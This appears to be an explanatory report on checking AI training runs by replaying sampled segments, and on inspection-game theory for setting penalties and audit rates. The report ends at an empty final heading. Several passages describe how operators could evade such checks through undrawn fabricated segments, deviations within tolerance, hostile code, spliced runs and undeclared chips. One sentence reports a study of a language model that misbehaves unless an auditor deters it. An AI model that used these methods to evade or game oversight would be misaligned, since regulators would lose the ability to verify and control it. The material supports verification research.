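# Inspection games and deterrence when replaying a sample of a training run cannot catch every violation

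## Why replaying a sample of a training run leaves some cheating undetected

Training an AI model, such as a chatbot, means setting a very long list of numbers called its weights. At each step, a computer runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error in the output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times, with a new batch each time, and the largest runs occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The company or state in charge of the run, called the operator, periodically saves a copy of the model's state.

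Two training runs can look identical from outside and produce very different models. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, pointed out that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A government that wants to limit the computing power used to train a model, or keep cyberattack code out of its training data, therefore has to know what happened inside the run. The problem is worse between rival states because neither can regulate the other's companies. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain from restraint but neither can count on the other. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, argue that a way to check compliance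 could allow China and the United States to agree on more.

US President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on 29 September 2026 on voluntary standards that include independent audits, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). In early December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the labs would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. If an operator declares what it computed, on what data and with what code, an auditor could test the declaration by redoing some of the computation.

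### How replay works

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed "Proof-of-Learning" to settle disputes over who owns a model. Someone who claims to have trained the model hands over its intermediate states, and a sceptic recomputes part of the training between them. Shavit built this into a scheme for enforcing rules. Chips would log fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments, operators would keep a transcript of each run that accounts for those fingerprints, and governments would track who owns which chips. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then developed ways to test such transcripts and tried them on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

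Recomputing the whole run would be the obvious check, but a government that did so routinely would, as Choi and colleagues noted, need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. So the inspector, the party that does the checking, takes a sample:

1. The operator cuts the run into segments, each the stretch between two saved states, and records which data it used in which order.
2. It commits to this log by handing over a hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the log afterwards.
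3. The inspector draws some segments at random. The share drawn is the replay rate.
4. For each one, the inspector loads the starting state and recomputes the segment with the declared code and data.
5. The inspector compares the result with the end state in the log and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a set tolerance.

The inspector has to draw the sample after the operator has committed to the whole run. If the inspector instead reveals a fixed number of draws gradually while training continues, an operator who has seen the last one can fabricate the rest of the run at no risk, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) describe in *SciCheck*, a system for checking training in scientific work.

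Nguyen and colleagues divide the gap between the logged and recomputed end states by the distance the weights moved during the recomputed segment. A perfect match scores 0. If the operator skipped the work and logged the starting state again as the end state, the score is 1, because the gap equals the full distance the weights moved.

None of this is ready for a treaty. Replay gives the inspector's computers access to the operator's data and weights, so Shavit proposed doing it on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve and expect most of the methods they survey to need years of research first. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot yet be verified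 but could be after about five years of serious effort. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and found that only three included rerunning declared work.

### Three ways past the check

A violation can survive because the random draw passes over it, because the comparison forgives it, or because it lies where recomputation cannot reach.

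The simplest reason is that the sample may include none of the fabricated segments. Nguyen and colleagues trained small networks, fabricated the last tenth of some runs, and replayed ten random segments of each. With their image classifier, 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed, and in 21 of those 22 none of the ten draws landed on a fabricated segment. Tampering with a single segment, say to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), is much harder still to catch. In Nguyen and colleagues' runs, the chance of drawing that one segment was between 1.5% and 12%. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a check using much less compute than the original run is nearly certain to miss a false declaration that differs from the truth in only a few data points, so they concentrate on large deviations. This limit matters less for a rule about the bulk of the training data, which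 is hard to break in a handful of segments, than for a rule against backdoors, since planting one may take only a single segment.

The same arithmetic applies to Shavit's plan for inspecting chips. Inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days among 100,000 chips, if the run used 10<sup>25</sup> operations. For a run the size of GPT-3, about thirty times smaller, they would need to examine about 24,000.

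Replaying a segment can miss cheating even when the inspector picks a segment that contains it. Chips round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding, so two honest computations of the same segment differ slightly. The inspector therefore has to accept differences up to some tolerance, and cheating that stays within it goes undetected. In the 22nd run that fooled Nguyen and colleagues, the inspector did replay the segment in which training had stopped. The first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, so its error was only 0.58, below the tolerance of 0.65 for that model. A tighter tolerance would have caught it but would also have raised more false alarms on honest runs. Choi and colleagues describe setting the tolerance as a direct trade-off between missed cheating and false alarms.

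How much an operator can do inside the tolerance is less clear. In *OVIG*, a system for checking training that a customer has outsourced, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured honest drift across ten types of chip and set their boundary at three times that amount. They state that the system does not aim to detect deviations within this boundary. They also searched, as an attacker would, for changes small enough to pass that would still alter the model's behaviour in a chosen way, and found none in their tests. This is encouraging for tight boundaries but provides little evidence about a tolerance of 0.65. Su and colleagues also warn that longer segments, which save storage, may need a looser boundary.

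Replay would also miss some violations even if the inspector recomputed every segment. Some of these take place outside the logged run. An operator can declare one clean run, pass every check on it, and train the forbidden model elsewhere. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses of chips are what the operator says they are and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Replay helps only with the first. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden chips the harder part, and report that of roughly 20 million frontier AI chips worldwide, between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. For chips the inspector knows about, Scher and Thiergart suggest accounting for their hours, so that too few unexplained hours remain for a secret run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without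 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing all traffic in and out of a data centre, which the operator must later match to its declared work.

Other violations are recorded in the log and still replay correctly. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with values computed in advance and disguised as data. An inspector who reruns this code gets exactly the declared result. An operator can also splice together genuine stretches of different runs, so that the only discrepancies are at the few joins. Inspectors can easily detect splicing by checking that every segment starts from the state in which the previous one ended. Hostile code is harder to detect. Baker and colleagues list many other tests that might expose it, from inspecting how the code is structured to checking that the model has "memorised" the data it saw last, but they say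 it is unclear which combination would suffice.

### A running example

Suppose the operator has fabricated 20 segments of a declared run of 10,000. If the inspector replays a fabricated segment, the comparison exposes it with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the deviation falls within the tolerance and goes undetected. The inspector replays a share *r* of all segments.

Any one fabricated segment has a chance *r* of coming up in the draw and then a 0.9 chance of failing the comparison, so the audit exposes it with probability 0.9*r* and misses it with probability 1 − 0.9*r*. The operator gets away with the whole violation only if the audit misses all 20, which has probability (1 − 0.9*r*)<sup>20</sup>. The detection probability *p*, the chance that the audit as a whole exposes the violation, is what remains:

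*p* = 1 − (1 − 0.9*r*)<sup>20</sup>

| Replay rate *r* | Segments replayed | Detection probability *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 17% |
| 5% | 500 | 60% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 85% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 98% |

At low replay rates, nearly all misses occur because the sample contains no fabricated segments. A flawless comparison would raise the detection probability *p* at a 5% replay rate only from 60% to 64%. The number of fabricated segments matters far more. With one instead of 20, *p* at the same replay rate falls to 4.5%. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 replays are enough to catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the work is fake. Here the fake share is 0.2%, and catching 95% takes about 1,550 replays.

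The formula treats the 20 segments as independent, both in whether each is drawn and in whether comparison exposes it. If the inspector instead picks exactly 500 segments, the draws are not quite independent, but *p* changes by no more than a tenth of a percentage point. Assuming independent comparisons may matter more, because an operator would probably fabricate all 20 segments by the same trick, and a trick that stays within the tolerance once may do so every time. In the extreme case, the trick has a 0.9 chance of being visible in all 20 segments and otherwise shows in none. At a 5% replay rate, *p* then drops only to 58%, but it cannot exceed 90% however many segments the inspector replays.

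The formula does not cover violations that are missing from the log or that replay correctly. For these violations, *p* is zero at any replay rate unless another check finds them.

### From a probability to a decision

Whether a 17% chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating depends on what the operator stands to gain or lose. Shavit, and later Choi and colleagues, assume a "covert adversary", someone who would like to break the rule but will do so only if they can still appear compliant. An inspector can deter such an operator without catching every violation, as long as cheating doesn't seem worth the risk. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, deal with this kind of choice. A tram ride can illustrate their basic terms.

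A ticket costs €3 and the fine for travelling without one is €60. The rider's payoffs, which measure how good or bad each outcome is, are −3 for buying a ticket, 0 for riding free unnoticed and −60 for getting caught. The expected value of a choice is the average of its payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If the company checks one passenger in ten, riding free has an expected value of −6 (0.9 × 0 plus 0.1 × −60), so buying a ticket is cheaper. If it checks one in fifty, riding free costs €1.20 on average, which is less than the price of a ticket.

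Suppose each check also costs the company €1.20 in wages. If every rider paid, the company would save money by checking nobody. Riders would then notice and stop paying, and fines would again cover the cost of checks. No pair of fixed choices is stable, but there is a stable pair of mixed strategies, which are choices each side makes at random with set probabilities. The company checks 5% of passengers, and riders skip the ticket on 2% of trips. At a 5% checking rate, riding free costs €3 on average, the same as a ticket. With 2% of riders dodging, a check brings in €1.20 in fines on average, the same as it costs. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

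Replaying part of a training run is less reliable than checking a passenger's ticket. A ticket inspector can immediately tell who has no ticket and does not fine passengers who have one. An inspector of training runs can recompute a fabricated segment and miss the fraud, or recompute an honest one and raise a false alarm over rounding errors. Replaying more segments also produces more false alarms against honest operators. Operators differ in how much they would gain by cheating and in what penalties they could face afterwards. The inspector therefore has to work out what detection probability is enough to deter each operator and how much of a burden it would place on honest ones.

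## How large a penalty makes a small chance of detection enough

An operator that fabricates part of a training run gains *G* if the audit misses the fraud and loses *F* if the audit exposes it. The gain *G* might be the training costs the operator avoided or the value of a forbidden model. The penalty *F* covers fines, lost customers, trade sanctions and any other consequences. Both amounts are relative to the payoff of an honest run, which counts as zero.

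Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, worked out when this bet is a bad one for a state under an arms-control treaty:

1. Cheating brings *G* with probability 1 − *p* and −*F* with probability *p*, so its expected value is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*.
2. Complying brings 0, so cheating is the worse choice if (1 − *p*)*G* − *pF* < 0.
3. Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives *G* < *p*(*G* + *F*), or *p* > *G*/(*G* + *F*).

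Avenhaus writes the same condition as β < 1/(1 + *d*/*b*), where *d* is the gain, *b* is the penalty and β is the chance that the inspector misses the violation. The fraction *G*/(*G* + *F*) is the deterrence threshold. The inspector has to catch more than half of all violations if the penalty equals the gain, and more than a tenth if the penalty is nine times the gain.

For the tram ride, *G* is the €3 fare and *F* is €57, the fine minus the fare, so the formula gives the same 5% checking rate as before. Avenhaus reports that Munich's transport association checked passengers at roughly the rate this calculation gives. Its fines covered only about half the inspectors' cost, though in theory they should have covered all of it. One reason Avenhaus gives is that habitual fare dodgers learned to recognise the inspectors, so the checks were not really random.

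Avenhaus's basic treaty model leaves out false alarms and, unlike the tram game, the cost of inspecting. The inspector therefore has no reason to stop checking, and full compliance can last as long as *p* stays above the threshold. Arms-control officials have often objected that using such models means suspecting states that have ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that complying is better without working out what a state could expect from cheating.

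Solving the same inequality for the penalty gives *F* > *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*. In the running example, with 20 fabricated segments out of 10,000, *F* must exceed about 5*G* at a 1% replay rate, about 0.7*G* at 5%, and about 0.18*G* at 10%.

These figures assume that exposure wipes out the gain. That is reasonable if a customer refuses to pay for fake training, but an operator that has secretly trained a forbidden model may still have a copy after being caught. If the operator keeps the gain either way, deterrence requires *p* × fine > *G*. This adds *G* to each figure in the running example, so the fine must exceed 6*G* at a 1% replay rate and 1.7*G* at 5%. A fine smaller than the gain would deter nobody in this case, even if the inspector caught every violation. Destroying the forbidden model, or keeping it off the market, can therefore matter as much as the size of the fine.

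### Heavier penalties instead of more inspections

Replaying segments takes computing time, whereas writing a larger fine into a law or treaty takes almost no resources. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968 that revived the economic study of law enforcement, Becker (1974) added up what crime costs society: the harm itself, the police and courts, and the punishments. If offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, the state can halve the chance of conviction and double the fine without changing the expected fine. Offenders then commit as many crimes and do as much harm as before, but the state spends less on police and courts. The state can repeat this step, so the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine.

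For training runs, a large penalty would greatly reduce how much the inspector has to replay. A penalty of 50*G* lowers the threshold to about 2%, which the inspector in the running example could reach by replaying about 11 of 10,000 segments.

In practice, the violator's wealth limits the fine, because nobody can pay more than they own. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that, for risk-neutral offenders, Becker's argument implies a fine equal to the offender's entire wealth. A start-up with assets of $20 million and a chance to gain $100 million has little reason to fear a $500 million fine.

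Collecting the penalty in advance at least ensures that the money is available. In the outsourced-training system of Su and colleagues, the company doing the training puts down a deposit, which it forfeits if an audit finds a deviation. The deposit must cover the training costs that a cheat would avoid, any private benefit from cheating, and payment for the committee that judges the case. This suits a commercial contract better than a treaty, because a state would have to place a very large sum under someone else's control.

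A harsh penalty also deters only if someone is prepared to impose it. Becker notes that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe, and that eighteenth-century English law threatened death for many lesser crimes but courts seldom carried it out. If doubling a penalty halves the chance that anyone imposes it, the larger penalty deters slightly less than the smaller one, because more cheats keep their gain. The problem is probably worse between rival states, because a severe response could endanger the agreement, and states have often held back under past arms-control treaties.

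Becker and later writers add two further drawbacks of very high penalties. They ruin the few violators who get caught while others who did the same thing go free, and a society may object to that. Polinsky and Shavell note that they also give violators a reason to spend more on hiding. An operator facing a penalty of 50*G* could justify spending a lot on research into fabrications that stay within the inspector's tolerance, and *p* would then be lower than the inspector thinks.

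Actual penalties are far below Becker's extreme. Polinsky and Shavell cite US tax enforcement in 1995, when 1.7% of individual returns were audited and the usual civil penalty was 20% of the unpaid tax. Someone who evades $1 of tax gains $1 if undetected and loses 20 cents on top of the tax if caught, so the chance of detection must exceed 83% for evasion to lose money on average. Polinsky and Shavell also cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on US corporations averaged a third of the harm the corporations had caused.

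### Fines in current AI laws

Two recent laws show what penalties legislators have been willing to set for AI developers. Neither requires replay audits, so the calculations below only show how likely detection would have to be for fines of this size to deter violations if an inspector used them to back such audits.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million that fail to publish required safety documents, make false statements about catastrophic risk, fail to report serious incidents or break their own safety rules. If cheating on a training run were worth $100 million, a $1 million fine would deter it only if the chance of detection were above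 99%. A $3 million fine would lower that threshold to 97%.

The earlier version of the act set maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. With a $10 million fine, the threshold would have been 91%. In the running example, an inspector would need to replay about 13% of the run to reach 91% and about 23% to reach 99%. If the operator fabricates every segment with the same trick, the inspector may be unable to reach either level, because *p* then cannot exceed 90%.

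The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If cheating were worth €100 million, the threshold would be 25%, which the inspector in the running example could reach by replaying 1.6% of the run. For a company with a turnover of €500 million or less, the maximum is €15 million, and the threshold for the same gain would be 87%.

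The Commission must keep its fines proportionate and take into account the gravity and duration of the infringement, so an operator would not necessarily expect the maximum. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can also order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. A provider that expects to earn billions from a model could lose far more from such an order than from the fine. The same regulation allows the Commission's evaluators to request a model's source code and weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. Replay would need some of the same access, along with the training data and saved intermediate states.

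All these calculations depend on *G*, which nobody outside the company knows. The $100 million gain is only an illustration. If the real figure is ten times higher, the €300 million fine deters only when the probability of detection is above 77%, instead of 25%.

### How much to cheat

So far the operator could only comply or fabricate 20 segments, but a real operator could also fabricate five or fifty. A larger violation usually brings a larger gain, but the inspector is also more likely to find it. The penalty has to make cheating unprofitable even at the size that is best for the operator.

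Suppose each fabricated segment is worth $5 million, so 20 are worth $100 million, and the inspector replays 5% of the run. The penalty needed to deter a violation of 20 segments is $66 million, and the inspector sets it at $70 million.

| Fabricated segments | Gain if undetected | Detection probability *p* | Average payoff with a $70 million penalty | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
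| 1 | $5 million | 4.5% | +$1.6 million | $106 million |
| 8 | $40 million | 31% | +$6.1 million | $90 million |
| 20 | $100 million | 60% | −$2.3 million | $66 million |
| 40 | $200 million | 84% | −$27 million | $38 million |

The $70 million penalty stops the operator from fabricating 20 segments. But the operator can fabricate eight instead and gain $6.1 million on average, the most it can expect from a violation of any size. To make violations of every size unprofitable, the inspector has to raise the penalty above $106 million or replay more of the run. The smallest violation requires the largest penalty here because it is so hard to find.

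*ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), gives similar figures for a run of 200 steps of which the auditor replays 10. The penalty has to exceed 19 times the operator's gain if the operator altered one step, 3.38 times if it altered five and 1.45 times if it altered ten. If the gain grows in proportion to the number of altered steps, these penalties are 19, 16.9 and 14.5 times the gain from a single step, so larger violations need only a somewhat smaller penalty. The calculation assumes that the penalty is enforceable, and the experiments tested whether the system detects tampering but did not test whether it deters operators.

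Examples with large violations can therefore make sampling look more effective than it is. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers audits of fine-tuning and everyday use of proprietary models, describes a customer who checks 1% of 1,000 blocks of computation and has a 65% chance of catching a provider that tampered with 100 of them. A penalty of 0.54*G* would deter that. If the provider tampered with only one block, the customer's chance of catching it would fall to 1% and the penalty would have to exceed 99*G*.

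The size of violation that is hardest to deter depends on how the operator's gain grows with the number of segments. An operator gains little by exceeding a limit on a run's total computing power by a few segments, so the inspector can ignore the top rows of the table. With a backdoor, a single segment may bring the operator the whole $100 million. To deter that at a 5% replay rate, the penalty would have to exceed $2.1 billion.

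Very large violations become the main concern if the operator's trick can fool the comparison every time. If *p* stays at 90%, the penalty must exceed a ninth of the gain. Fabricating 1,000 segments at $5 million each would bring the operator $5 billion, and deterring it would require a penalty of more than $556 million, over five times what deters a single segment. Replaying more segments would not help, so the inspector would need a tighter tolerance or a different kind of check.

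Polinsky and Shavell's rule for a risk-neutral violator sets the fine equal to the harm divided by the detection probability. At a 5% replay rate, that is 1.7 times the harm for 20 fabricated segments and 22 times the harm for one. This is hard to reconcile with the legal principle that a penalty should be proportionate to the offence. A court that considered only the seriousness of the violation would fine the operator very little for a single segment, and the expected fine would be close to nothing.

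### The covert adversary

Cryptographers reached a similar idea while studying how parties who distrust each other can compute a joint result, such as the outcome of an auction, without revealing their private data. Traditionally, they designed protocols for one of two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" party follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives, while a "malicious" party may do anything. Protecting against malicious parties required a lot of computation and communication, but protocols that guarded only against semi-honest ones were often too weak.

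Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, defined the covert adversary, the cautious cheat that Shavit's scheme assumes. They had in mind companies and institutions that cannot risk embarrassment and bad press. They expect that such an adversary may weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating, rather than always avoiding the risk. Their definition therefore includes a deterrence factor, ε, which is the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat.

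One of their protocols works much like replay. The sender prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the receiver opens all but one at random to check them, then uses the remaining copy. If the sender has tampered with one copy, the tampering goes undetected only if the receiver leaves that copy unopened. The protocol also splits each piece of the receiver's input into random shares to block another attack. With three copies and three shares, ε is 1/2, and with ten of each it is about 9/10. By the threshold formula, the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating to deter it in the first case, and a ninth of that gain in the second.

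Replay alone offers weak protection by this standard, because the deterrence factor ε has to hold for every way of cheating, including the least visible. In the running example at a 5% replay rate, ε is at most 4.5%, the probability of catching a single fabricated segment. If the rule also forbids training on undeclared chips, ε for replay alone is zero. An inspector who relies on the covert-adversary model has to know which violations the quoted probability covers.

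Aumann and Lindell's strictest definition also requires that a cheat who gets caught gain nothing from the attempt. They compare dropping this requirement to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. Applied to training runs, it means that an operator caught training a forbidden model would have to forfeit the model and keep no copy.

*Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes another gap in their original model: the honest party may know that the other side cheated but be unable to prove it to anyone else. In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi closed the gap by adding a proof that any third party can check. A penalty that depends on a court or on other governments needs this kind of evidence. Replay can supply some of it, because the operator has already committed to its log and a second inspector can recompute the same segment. But that inspector would also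 need access to the operator's data and weights.

Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies the covert-adversary model to an agreement between rival states. Devices on a data centre's network cables would record fingerprints of the traffic, while the operator kept the data. The inspector could later demand a random sample of that data and have it checked in a sealed environment, partly by recomputing the work. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, which rules out checking everything.

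In the draft, deterrence requires the chance of detection times the penalty to exceed the expected gain. This is the stricter version of the threshold, which holds even if a cheat who is caught keeps the gain. Cankaya's main argument for relying on it is that an openly hostile attacker can try again after every failure, but a single mistake exposes a covert one. Several imperfect checks can therefore be combined to raise the chance of detection. Three independent checks that each catch 30% of violations would together catch about 66%.

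An attacker could weaken this advantage by practising. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a copy of the verification system, secretly test attacks on it and use only those that worked reliably, but argues that such an attack would still have to get past every layer at once. However, detection rates measured against ordinary attempts would overstate *p* for an attack chosen this way, and the layers would not be independent if the attacker had picked a method that defeats them all.

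Detection also has to lead to a penalty. A mismatch could come from cheating, from a cosmic ray flipping a bit in a chip's memory or from a fault in the inspector's software, and Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if a cheat can blame a malfunction. Suppose the operator in the running example can explain away half the alarms and keep its gain. At a 5% replay rate, the probability of exposure followed by a penalty falls from 60% to 30%, and the penalty needed rises from 0.7*G* to 2.3*G*. Treating every mismatch as cheating would restore the 60% but also punish honest operators for technical faults. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system for typical faults beforehand and to agree on how an investigation would proceed. Each stage would require more disclosure, until the investigation establishes whether the cause was technical or deliberate.

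## What announcing the replay rate in advance changes

An inspector that has not committed to a replay rate can decide for each training run whether an audit is worth its cost. Each side's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do.

In the tram example, the stable rates were those at which each side's two options pay equally well. Avenhaus gives the general solution. The company checks a share of trips equal to the fare divided by the fine (5% in the example), and riders dodge the fare on a share equal to the cost of a check divided by the fine (2%). The fare affects how often the company checks but not how often riders dodge. After wages, the company keeps an average of €2.94 a trip.

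Suppose fabricating 20 segments of a training run is worth $100 million to the operator and the penalty is also $100 million. An audit replays 5% of the run, costs the inspector $2 million and exposes the violation with probability 60%. An undetected violation does $100 million of harm, which exposure would prevent. Deterring the operator takes a 50% chance of exposure, so the inspector has to audit 83% of runs (83% of 60% is 50%). An audit breaks even for the inspector when operators cheat in 3.3% of runs, since it then prevents $2 million of harm on average.

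Some cheating always remains in this game. If every operator complied, the inspector would save $2 million a run by dropping the audits, and operators could then cheat safely. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, found the same for treaty inspections that sometimes miss a violation. When both sides choose at the same time, their game has three possible equilibria, and the inspected state is not certain to comply in any of them.

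A cheating rate of 3.3% is easy to understand for tram riders but harder for a handful of AI developers, who presumably don't choose at random whether to break a treaty. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, point out that neither side has a reason to stick to the equilibrium proportions, because both of its options have the same expected payoff. They use an explanation from the game theorist John Harsanyi (1973), in which each side knows some small fact about its own situation that the other doesn't, such as what an audit costs or how likely an appeal against a fine is to succeed. Each side therefore has a definite best choice, but that choice looks random to the other. On this reading, 3.3% is the inspector's estimate of the chance that this particular operator has reason to cheat.

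### The penalty paradox

The 3.3% cheating rate does not depend on the penalty. Raising the penalty from $100 million to $400 million lowers the deterrence threshold from 50% to 20%, so the inspector needs to audit only 33% of runs instead of 83%. But an audit still costs $2 million and prevents the same harm, so operators continue to cheat in 3.3% of runs.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that this holds for law enforcement in general, so a harsher penalty changes how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate. Tsebelis blamed the contrary belief on the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to speeding. Becker's case for heavy fines is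 open to this criticism because it treats the chance of conviction as something the state simply sets.

In Chiarini and Marzano's account, a harsher penalty first reduces crime. The police notice and cut back enforcement, and offenders then return until crime is back at its old level.

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, derived several "paradoxes of information", one of which is that countries use verification technology less often the better it is. Suppose cheaper computing lets the inspector replay 10% of a run for the same $2 million, giving each audit an 85% chance of exposing the violation. The inspector then audits 59% of runs instead of 83%, and a cheating operator's overall risk of exposure stays at 50%. Cheating still falls in this case, from 3.3% to 2.4% of runs, because each audit prevents more harm.

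The paradox does not hold for the tram, because the company keeps the fines. A larger fine makes checking worthwhile even when dodgers are rare. If the fine doubles to €120, the company checks 2.5% of trips instead of 5%, but riders also dodge on only 1% of trips instead of 2%.

Chiarini and Marzano make this their main objection to Tsebelis, whose result requires that the offender's punishment not affect the enforcer's payoff. They illustrate it with a tax game in which the agency collects both the unpaid tax and a penalty. At the 20% penalty that applied in the United States in 1995, the agency would have to audit 83% of returns. If the tax due is $10,000 and an audit costs $500, 4.2% of taxpayers evade. Raising the penalty to 100% lowers the audit rate to 50% and evasion to 2.5%. Citing Italy's experience with tax evasion, they add that harsher penalties help only if punishment is certain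 and the government can enforce it.

For training runs, the effect of a larger penalty depends on who receives it and who pays to impose it. In each row below, the inspector audits 83% of runs under the smaller penalty and 33% under the larger one.

| What the penalty does to the inspector | Cheating rate, $100 million penalty | Cheating rate, $400 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.3% | 3.3% |
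| The inspector keeps it | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Imposing it costs the inspector a tenth of its value | 3.7% | 5.6% |

A national regulator that keeps its fines fits the middle row. Rival states probably fit the last row better, because trade sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. A larger penalty would then increase cheating, since the inspector would have less to gain from catching anyone.

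Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, set two further limits on the paradox. When both sides choose at the same time, it holds only if they have a few separate options, such as auditing or not auditing, and only if the change in payoffs is small enough. In the running example, with a penalty of $50 million, the operator would always cheat, even if every run were audited at a 5% replay rate. Raising the penalty to $100 million cuts cheating from 100% of runs to 3.3%. Once the penalty is above $66 million, the point at which auditing every run becomes enough to deter the operator, further increases leave the cheating rate unchanged.

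The paradox that penalties change police behaviour but not crime disappears when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied to critics with two richer models, one in which each side is unsure about the other and one with more than two options. The paradox held in both. The dispute is therefore mostly about which game resembles real enforcement. Researchers have since tested the paradox on people in laboratories. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, found the same structure when training a language model alongside an auditor. Stronger penalties deter the model from misbehaving but also weaken the auditor's incentive to check.

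### A binding announcement

In Maschler (1966), *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, the inspector may announce its mixed strategy in advance. The other side cannot do the same, because it has already promised to comply and cannot openly threaten to break its word. Game theorists call this inspector leadership.

The inspector announces how often it will check but not when. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes a "roulette wheel", or any other device that calls for an inspection with a probability both sides can verify. The inspector must follow the result even when it would prefer not to inspect.

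In the running example, with the penalty back at $100 million, the inspector announces what share of runs it will audit:

1. If it announces less than 83%, cheating pays on average, so the operator cheats.
2. If it announces more than 83%, cheating loses money on average, so the operator complies.
3. At exactly 83%, the operator does equally well either way.

In the third case the operator is indifferent, so it might cheat. The inspector could then announce 84% instead and secure compliance for an extra $20,000 a run. Cheating at 83% therefore can't be part of an equilibrium, and von Stengel shows that the only equilibrium is an announcement of 83% followed by compliance. A real inspector would announce slightly more than 83% to avoid relying on the operator's goodwill.

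The audit rate is the same as without an announcement, but cheating falls from 3.3% of runs to none. The inspector's average loss falls from $3.3 million a run to $1.7 million, which is the cost of the audits. The operator's average payoff is zero in both games. In Kilgour and Brams's model, which includes a wider range of costs and benefits, the announcement generally leaves both sides better off. The announcement works only if an inspection is likely enough to detect a violation. In this example, the detection probability must be above 50%. An audit at a 1% replay rate exposes only 17% of violations, so it would not deter the operator even if the inspector announced that it would audit every run.

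The tram company would gain nothing from announcing its inspection rate. If it committed to checking 5% of trips and everyone paid, it would keep €2.94 a trip, as before. A dodger who faces a €60 fine on one trip in twenty pays the company €3 a trip on average, the same as an honest rider. Announcing the rate helps when a violation does harm that the penalty does not repair, as a forbidden model might.

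When the inspector announces the audit rate in advance, larger penalties also work as Becker expected. With a penalty of $400 million, the inspector can announce audits of 33% of runs and still get full compliance, at an average cost of about $0.7 million a run. Replacing inspections with heavier penalties is therefore safe only if the inspector will carry out the remaining inspections.

An inspector of training runs can also announce a replay rate that applies to every run, instead of auditing only some runs. Replaying 3.8% of every run gives a 50% chance of detection, the same as auditing 83% of runs and replaying 5% of each. It takes about 380 replays per run instead of an average of 415, because the first replays in a run raise the chance of detection more than later ones do. At a 4% rate, a cheating operator would lose about $4 million on average, which leaves a small margin.

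An announced replay rate of 4% deters only a violation of 20 segments. An operator who can earn $5 million from a single fabricated segment would still find cheating worthwhile. With a $100 million penalty, the inspector has to announce a rate of about 5.3% to deter violations of every size.

### What would make a replay rate binding

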